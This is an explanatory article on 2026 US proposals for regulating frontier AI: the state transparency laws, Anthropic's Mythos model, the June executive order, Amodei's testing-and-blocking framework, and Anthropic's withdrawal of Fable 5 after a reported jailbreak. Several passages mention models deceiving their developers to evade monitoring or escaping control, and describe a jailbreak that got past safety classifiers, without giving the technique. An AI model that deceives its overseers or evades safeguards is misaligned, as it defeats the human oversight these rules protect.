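# The Amodei, Altman and Hassabis plans for regulating frontier AI, 2026

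## How frontier AI was checked in the United States before June 2026

In the summer of 2026 the heads of three competing AI companies each published a plan for regulating the most capable AI models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his on 10 June, two days before the US government froze two of Anthropic's models. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed in the *Financial Times* at the start of July, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his on 14 July. People often date all three plans to July because press coverage in the middle of that month, such as Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, presented them together.

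Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted someone other than the developer to examine frontier models before the public could use them, which would have been new in the United States. Until then, American developers had mostly tested their own models and reported the results themselves. Where there were laws on this, they required developers to be open about their testing.

### Frontier models and self-reported testing

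A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so American states have instead used a compute threshold, a cutoff based on the amount of arithmetic used in training. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting later rounds of training as well as the original run. All three states impose their heavier duties only on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

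Pre-release testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities before customers or the public can use it. Testers mainly check whether the model can carry out cyberattacks or help someone else do so, whether it would give real help to a person trying to make a biological weapon, and whether it might escape its developer's control, for instance by deceiving the people who monitor it. The state laws cover these dangers with the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Information that anyone could have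 found elsewhere does not count.

Under self-reporting, the developer chose and ran the tests, decided what result would count as dangerous, and published the outcome, usually in a document called a system card or model card. Some developers brought in independent evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a model or review the developer's tests, but the developer decided how far to involve them. The obvious weakness was that a company judged whether its own product was safe to sell. The reports were also inconsistent. In 2025, California's legislators found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

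An executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 told companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government before release. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, the tests included whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry, and Republicans and much of the industry considered this an overreach. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Three days later he signed another that, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, effectively ended the testing requirements. The changes ended a plan for the Commerce Department to collect the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.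 Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that such tools were meant to reveal the risks that alarmed the Trump administration a year later.

The government still had a testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that CAISI was running on $15 million a year, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million to carry out its duties under Trump's AI action plan. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law, which left such legislation to the states.

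### The state transparency laws

Three states passed similar laws on frontier AI, but only California's was in force in early June 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed that law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

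| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 (final version) | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, of compliance with the law |
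| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |

SB 53 (archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) mainly requires large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model), how it uses outside testers, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. By the time it releases a new frontier model, the company must also publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. About every three months, it sends the state a confidential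 summary of its assessments of internal use.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which are defined narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, or leads to one of the catastrophic harms. One category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

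The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this almost word for word. It shortens the deadline for incident reports and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Illinois went further by requiring an annual audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as the first of its kind. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. But the auditor checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework required, so a developer that complied with both could pass with a model that an independent evaluator would consider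 dangerous.

Under the three state laws, a developer sets its own danger thresholds. The state can punish it for breaking its published promises or making misleading statements, but not for promising too little. None of the laws gives an official the authority to stop a model's release or have it withdrawn. New York and Illinois come closest, since they forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the running costs. But this is only a registration requirement. No official has to approve the model, and the penalty for not complying is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The larger fines are also modest. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as "large".

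*Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that contains Amodei's June plan, explains why Anthropic settled for disclosure rules despite its worries about catastrophe. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law written too early might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Disclosure would produce evidence that legislators could use to write narrower and better rules later. Few policymakers were willing to go beyond a hands-off approach at the time anyway. Anthropic backed all three state laws and argued for a federal transparency standard. The argument is reasonable for the conditions of 2024, but it depends on legislators acting in time once the evidence arrives.

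### Claude Mythos Preview

For many people in Washington, the evidence came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company had spent several weeks using the model to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's developers do not know about. Anthropic reported thousands of them, many critical, in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos had found nearly all of them without human steering. According to Anthropic's technical account, many had gone unrepaired for ten or twenty years, in some of the most heavily examined software in the world.

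Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* explains that automated tools had found software flaws for decades, but that turning a flaw into an exploit (working code that uses the flaw to break in) still slowed attackers down. Mythos could do both, so a person with access to a model like it would no longer need years of specialist training to attack a system that depended on unpatched software.

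All this was another self-report, from a company whose standing rose with the importance of its findings. Better evidence came from people who had to fix the bugs. According to figures relayed in *The Mythos Boomerang*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, against a monthly average of 20 to 30 the year before, and credited Mythos with finding 271 of them directly, or nearly two thirds. The same ability therefore also helps defenders, who can fix the flaws they find before attackers do.

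Anthropic limited Mythos to a selected group of companies and organisations, about 50 at first, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had comparable tools. SB 53 did not require this restraint. A developer that judged the risk differently could have released an equally capable model to everyone, as long as it published its transparency report by the day of release. I think the fact most relevant to the plans is that the most important precaution depended on one company's choice.

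The government's first worry was the financial system. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of leading financial firms, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In mid-April Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei. The administration was then in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which it had labelled a national security threat after the company refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Both sides tried to keep the dispute out of the meeting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the Treasury was among the agencies that wanted their own access to Mythos.

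Personnel changes also mattered. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had championed deregulation, left in late March, and Tech Brew described Wiles and Bessent, who took over much of his role, as more security-minded. By May the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", which the Food and Drug Administration must approve before sale. Axios reported in *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) that other officials, including Wiles, quickly played down the remark. Officials had come to see frontier models as a security problem but had not agreed on what to do about it.

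### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The executive order on AI reflected this disagreement. In late May the White House invited AI executives to a signing, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The order was the federal position when Amodei published his plan eight days later, and it is the baseline for all three plans.

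Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns defence against hackers. It tells agencies to strengthen government computer systems and has the Treasury set up a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Section 3, which covers the models themselves, gives three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to work out a scheme: the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Commerce Department, which houses the existing testing office, is only to be consulted.

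The scheme works in steps:

1. The agencies build a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and they settle how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets the definition.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
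4. Developer and government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The 30-day period is a maximum, and it ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was not especially good at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The order does not say what should happen if the government finds something alarming. Officials could share their assessment with the developer, who could still release the model.

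Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore cannot use this section to impose such a requirement. The clause does not prevent Congress from creating a licensing system, and it does not cancel powers that the government holds under other laws, such as export controls.

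When the draft seemed to have been shelved, analysts at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, set out several drawbacks of a voluntary scheme. Officials who help choose trusted partners can favour some companies over others, and those left off the list may be less prepared for new attacks. Outsiders cannot inspect a classified test, and a voluntary programme can become the template for a compulsory one. Reviews also take time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months, and at that rate about two rival models would come out during a 30-day review. The Lawfare analysts still thought the scheme justified, given the threat, and regarded the draft as a very modest intervention. Amodei welcomed the signed order as an incremental move towards a larger role for government, but asked for the mandatory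 testing that it had left out.

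## Amodei's plan, 10 June: mandatory testing and a government power to block release

Amodei's plan came in two documents on 10 June. In his essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues for binding federal rules and sketches them in five points. Anthropic (2026) published the details the same day in the *Advanced AI Framework*, a 19-page proposal. The documents differ most on blocking power, the legal authority to stop a model from being released or have it withdrawn. Amodei plainly asks for this power in the essay, while the framework contains a range of options for legislators, some of them mild.

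Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported the same day that the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Besides testing, Amodei proposed help for people who lose work to AI, such as wage insurance, and protections for civil liberties, such as a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

### Why Amodei moved beyond transparency

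Amodei begins by arguing that AI is advancing faster than Congress can legislate. In four years, AI models went from struggling to write a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. If the trend lasts another year or two, he expects systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Congress can take several years to pass a law, so if legislators start drafting one only once a danger is obvious, it may not pass until after the harm has occurred.

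On its own, this would have been a reason to legislate in 2023, when Anthropic asked only for disclosure. Amodei defends that choice by citing the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic had met a similar problem with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules. With a fixed list of requirements, he writes, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort (the figure seems illustrative), while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Amending a statute to fix such a mistake is much harder than rewriting a company's own policy.

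By June 2026 Amodei thought it was time to stop waiting. Mythos had shown that a frontier model could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He wrote that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI systems acting on their own might not be far behind. The evidence was strongest for cyberattacks, where there was a demonstration and Mozilla's repair figures supported it. For biology and loss of control he was mostly forecasting, yet he wanted mandatory testing for those as well. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that rules should wait until it is clear what form a risk takes. One defence is that testing for a risk that turns out to be small is a fairly light burden, although that assumes someone knows how to test for it.

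Amodei used the regulation of cars, aircraft and drugs as a guide for the new rules. The economy depends on these products, but they can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Governments allow them but do not rely on the manufacturer's word alone that they are safe. His main template is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Under his plan, the release of a frontier model that failed to meet high safety standards would be "blocked or reversed".

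He expects this comparison to go out of date, perhaps soon. The most powerful systems might come to resemble nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon, threatening all of humanity. He gives severe biological risk as an example of a danger that may be much harder to manage, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. More aggressive regulation might then be necessary, but in June he did not say which measures he had in mind or what evidence should trigger them. That is a weakness in an argument about slow legislatures, because someone would have to draft the stricter rules before the evidence for them was complete. By November he was proposing new principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

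### Which models and companies the rules would cover

The rules in Anthropic's framework apply only to developers that build models taking more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the three state laws.

A common rule of thumb links the threshold to the size of a model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word in the training text). Two of the six go into predicting the next token, and four into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. This gives:

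training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. With 200 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the rules apply if the company also meets the financial condition.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above Anthropic's 10²⁵? | Above the states' 10²⁶? |
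|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Compute is a rough proxy for danger. The 100-billion-parameter model crosses the threshold if its developer trains it on five trillion more tokens, even if the extra text makes it only slightly more capable. The formula also gives only a rough estimate of compute. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those should be counted. Later rounds of training add more operations, which the state laws explicitly include but the framework does not mention.

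Whether the rules apply also depends on a developer's finances. Suppose a start-up earns $100 million a year from AI and spends $400 million on research. It could train the 200-billion-parameter model and have no obligations under the framework. If its research budget then passed $1 billion, the rules would apply even if it had no revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as covered. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Amodei later pointed to such exemptions when critics accused him of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that benefit large companies by keeping out smaller rivals.

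The exemption reduces safety, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests eventually adding a threshold based on capabilities. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

### Testing, reports and outside evaluators

Covered developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. Automated research and development means AI systems doing research, including on AI itself, in ways that could make the other three risks worse. The list is much broader than the executive order's cyber tests, but it omits the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons covered by the state laws.

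Much of what Anthropic wants developers to publish resembles what California already requires. A developer would also name the executive responsible for its safety framework and certify every year that it had complied with the framework. It would publish a system card with any new model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards.

The main addition is a risk report at least every six months. It would estimate how much risk remains in each of the four areas after the company's safeguards, and it would include models that only the company's own staff use if they are substantially riskier than the public ones. Companies could redact trade secrets and security details, but readers of the public version should still be able to reach a similar conclusion about the overall risk as they would with all the company's information. Only someone who had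 seen both could tell whether a company had met this demanding standard.

Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as in California, but more events would count. For example, they would have to report any theft of a model's weights, even if it had caused no harm.

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to start working regularly with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff. In a published review, it would then state whether the developer's reasoning was sound, whether the redactions were justified, and whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. Unlike the Illinois auditors, who check only compliance, these evaluators would assess the level of risk.

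The evaluator could be a government agency or a private organisation. Amodei calls the private version a "regulatory markets" approach, in which the government authorises and inspects organisations that evaluate models against set standards. This could lead to what Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping", where developers tend to prefer the least demanding evaluator, giving evaluators who want customers a reason to demand less. The framework would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer. It also suggests that agencies could rate evaluators for rigour and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators, and their staff might have to wait before taking jobs at a developer.

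Random assignment would probably help most, because the developer would no longer choose its own evaluator. But it is only a suggestion, and legislators could require evaluations without it. Anthropic's own draft bill, which *Politico* published on 16 October after a leak, set no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators and let them certify themselves, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

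The security rules are meant to prevent model theft, which would make any restriction on a model's release useless. Developers would protect their weights and training systems against outsiders and their own staff. They would run regular penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found. Evaluators with access to models without the usual safeguards would need comparable security.

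Companies that failed to test, publish or report would face fines that rose with repeated violations and with global annual revenue. Anthropic gives no percentage. A hypothetical 1% fine would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue $500 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York or Illinois. Anthropic would also prohibit materially misleading statements about compliance and protect employees who report safety problems.

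### How the government could stop a model

The framework becomes more tentative on the subject of blocking. Elsewhere Anthropic lists "recommended" provisions, but here it lists "possible approaches" and says there is much room for debate. An agency would review the company's system cards and risk reports and the independent evaluations, and could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
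2. The evaluator was not independent enough or not qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
4. The risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the developer's models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could require the developer to restrict access to models people were already using.

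The framework allows legislators to limit these powers in several ways, which they can combine. They could require the agency to sue, so that a judge would decide. They could also adopt what Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", which would let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of a model's risk.

If an evaluator reports that a newly released model gives serious help to people trying to make a biological weapon, what the agency can do depends on the version of the power it has. In the strongest version, the agency orders the developer to restrict the model, and the developer can challenge the order in court. In a middle version, the agency has to sue, but a provisional restriction takes effect at once and lapses after a set period unless the court upholds it. In the weakest version, the agency can only ask a court for a fine, and the model stays available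 in the meantime. If the evaluator finds nothing wrong but the government's own scientists are alarmed, an agency with cabined discretion could act on the danger only if it could show that the evaluation was defective.

None of these versions requires a developer to wait for permission before each release. The developer publishes a system card when it releases the model, the evaluator reviews the periodic risk reports, and the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed". A company with no outstanding violations could therefore release a new model and face any consequences only afterwards. This is weaker than the essay suggests, since its comparison with the FAA implies that models are tested before release.

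Press summaries made the plan sound firmer and simpler than it was. In mid-July Axios wrote that Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release "from Day 1". The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* described an agency that could block a release outright. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) even said the plan gave outside auditors "effective veto power".

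These descriptions fit the essay's tone and the strongest version of the framework. But Anthropic says policymakers could begin with a lighter-touch approach and reconsider as AI improves and evaluators gain experience. The agency might need a court's approval, and outside evaluations might not begin until six months after the law passed. Evaluators would have no veto, because their findings would only allow the agency to act. Amodei did want compulsory testing from the start, backed by some legal means to "block or deter" dangerous releases.

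### The risk of political abuse

An administration with the power to block models could delay a disfavoured company's product or approve a friendly company's without proper scrutiny, and cite safety either way. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about this because it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk. The objection is also hard for Amodei to dismiss because he argues in the essay that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI.

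Besides court review and limits on the agency's discretion, Anthropic proposes a rule of equal treatment. The agency would hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and it could not favour or punish a developer for reasons unrelated to the evaluations or the four risks. Developers could challenge a decision through a fast-tracked review. These safeguards would make a formal order difficult to abuse, because the agency would have to base it on a specific violation. They would do less to prevent informal pressure. A developer can lose its lead over its rivals if a release is delayed by a few weeks, so an official might get what they wanted by hinting at a block, without issuing an order that a court could review.

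The safeguards also make it harder to stop a dangerous model, and the October draft bill suggests how Anthropic preferred to make that trade-off. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and could do so only if the risk was foreseeable, imminent and large enough to meet California's threshold for a catastrophe. Hashim adds that the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

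Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the role of the courts. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but the bar for using it should not be so high that the government never uses it when needed. He compared this to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should take the model down first and argue about it afterwards.

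The provisional restrictions in the June framework would come close to this while keeping a judge involved, and they seem like the better compromise. A mistaken restriction would lose the company some weeks of sales, but many people could die if the government waited and the danger was real. This reasoning depends on a firm time limit, because an agency that could keep renewing a provisional order would have the arbitrary power that Anthropic fears.

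### How far the comparison with aircraft holds

The FAA approves aircraft in stages, starting with a type certificate for the design. After auditing the manufacturer's quality system, the FAA issues a production certificate, which allows the company to build copies of the design, according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which a manufacturer with a production certificate can obtain without further proof. The FAA's *How it Works* divides the process into seven phases, beginning with a briefing on the proposed aircraft. The agency works closely with the manufacturer throughout so that the company knows which standards it has to meet.

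Aircraft manufacturers do much of the checking themselves. The FAA has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors and other specialists to oversee nearly all civil aircraft, engines and propellers in the country. To stretch this workforce, it authorises companies to have their own employees carry out certification tasks on its behalf, under a system it created in 2005 called Organization Designation Authorization. Government auditors found that manufacturers did more than 90% of the certification work on new aircraft and parts, according to AVweb's *FAA Doesn’t Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*. The practice is common around the world. According to a 2019 international review quoted in *Organisation Designation Authorisation (ODA)*, it gives regulators a pool of expertise, but they must keep supervising the companies closely.

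That review examined the Boeing 737 MAX, the best-known failure of the system. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported on the case in *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had not listened to engineers with relevant expertise during certification, and that production staff had worked under "relentless" schedule pressure. After more than 250 interviews, an expert panel reporting to the FAA found that some Boeing employees, including some who did certification work for the agency, doubted that they could report safety problems without retaliation.

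The government responded by taking back some of the work. In 2020 Congress limited which safety findings the FAA could delegate, as *Analysis of the Organization Designation Authorization in Aircraft Certification* (2022) describes. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. When the FAA restored part of this authority, it and Boeing issued certificates in alternate weeks, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*.

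An AI regulator would be even more tempted to delegate than the FAA, because the companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models. Anthropic's plan is stricter in one respect, because it would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer, whereas the FAA lets Boeing employees certify Boeing's work. The MAX is also a warning about updates, which AI companies release often. The FAA certified the plane as an amended version of a 1960s design. Under the framework, a new version of a model needs a system card only if it is materially more capable or less protected, and the developer initially decides whether it is.

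More fundamentally, an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA certifies it, so the manufacturer has to prove that the design is safe, and any delay keeps the aircraft on the ground. Under Anthropic's framework, a model goes on sale unless the agency acts, so delay favours the developer. Kahn reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objected that a "DMV for AI", named after the offices that issue American driving licences, would create long queues of models waiting for approval. That objection would apply to a system that required approval before release, as the FAA's does, but much less to Anthropic's published framework.

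The FAA also has established standards to test against, but few exist for frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that another federal proposal relied on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that did not yet exist. Anthropic admits that no mature system of independent evaluation exists, and proposes to address this by having evaluators publish their reasoning. Two competent evaluators could still disagree about the same model and have no agreed standard to settle the disagreement.

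Finally, many people will deliberately try to make AI models misbehave. Engineers can test an aircraft under the conditions it is likely to meet, but testers cannot anticipate every way people will try to get around a model's safeguards. If a serious problem appears, the FAA can ground a fleet, and a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters.

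### State laws and a coalition of democracies

A federal law could strengthen the existing state rules or replace them with something weaker. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI safety bill that would pre-empt (override) state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

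Anthropic said Congress should not pre-empt state law unless it passes a rigorous federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, it said, pre-emption should cover only the functions that the federal government takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators, and courts should resolve ambiguity in favour of the states. Under Anthropic's proposal, complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits under other state laws, and states would remain free to regulate matters such as child safety.

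Under this condition, the benchmark for a federal law is Anthropic's framework rather than the state laws, so the states have less protection than it may seem. For example, a federal law with the framework's 15-day deadline for incident reports could replace the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois.

Pre-emption also creates a timing problem, because it can take effect as soon as Congress passes a law, while building up tests and evaluators takes years. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that this could leave a gap after the state laws were gone but before the federal system worked. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Obernolte–Trahan proposal the best federal framework on frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. The strong federal law Anthropic demands would close the gap only if pre-emption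 waited until that law was working.

The company's draft bill fell short of its June position. According to Hashim, it would have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws and prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Cimino said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He added that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model.

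Neither federal nor state rules would cover every dangerous model, since some would come from small or foreign developers. The second half of Anthropic's framework therefore covers ways to limit the damage such models could do. Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments would monitor for new pathogens and stockpile protective equipment. The national cybersecurity agency would receive enough money to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as it does now, each in under seven days. Anthropic says that comparable plans for loss of control are much less developed.

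Amodei proposes an international coalition of democracies. Members would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. They would also adopt compatible safety rules, help defend one another against AI-enabled attacks, and reject the use of AI for repression. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries that met its standards. Amodei hopes the benefits of membership would eventually attract the whole world.

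The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes this as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". The comparison is fair, because Amodei likens a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. But he does not propose an international regulator. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, including decisions about testing models and blocking their release.

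## Washington restricts two companies' models, June and July

On Friday 12 June, two days after Amodei published his plan, the Commerce Department ordered his company, Anthropic, to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to customers the government had approved. Officials had no settled procedure for either step, because agencies were still working out the voluntary scheme that the 2 June executive order had called for.

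### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test these safeguards before launch.

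Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak with White House officials during a call about something else. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

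Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei realised that it would force the models offline and called Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m.

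According to News Times (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report, Lutnick used the letter to require Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties. The restriction applied "until further notice" and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Since the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, it could comply only by cutting off Americans too.

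The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and Rozenshtein (2026) set out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that Amazon's researchers had only got Fable to find some minor software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

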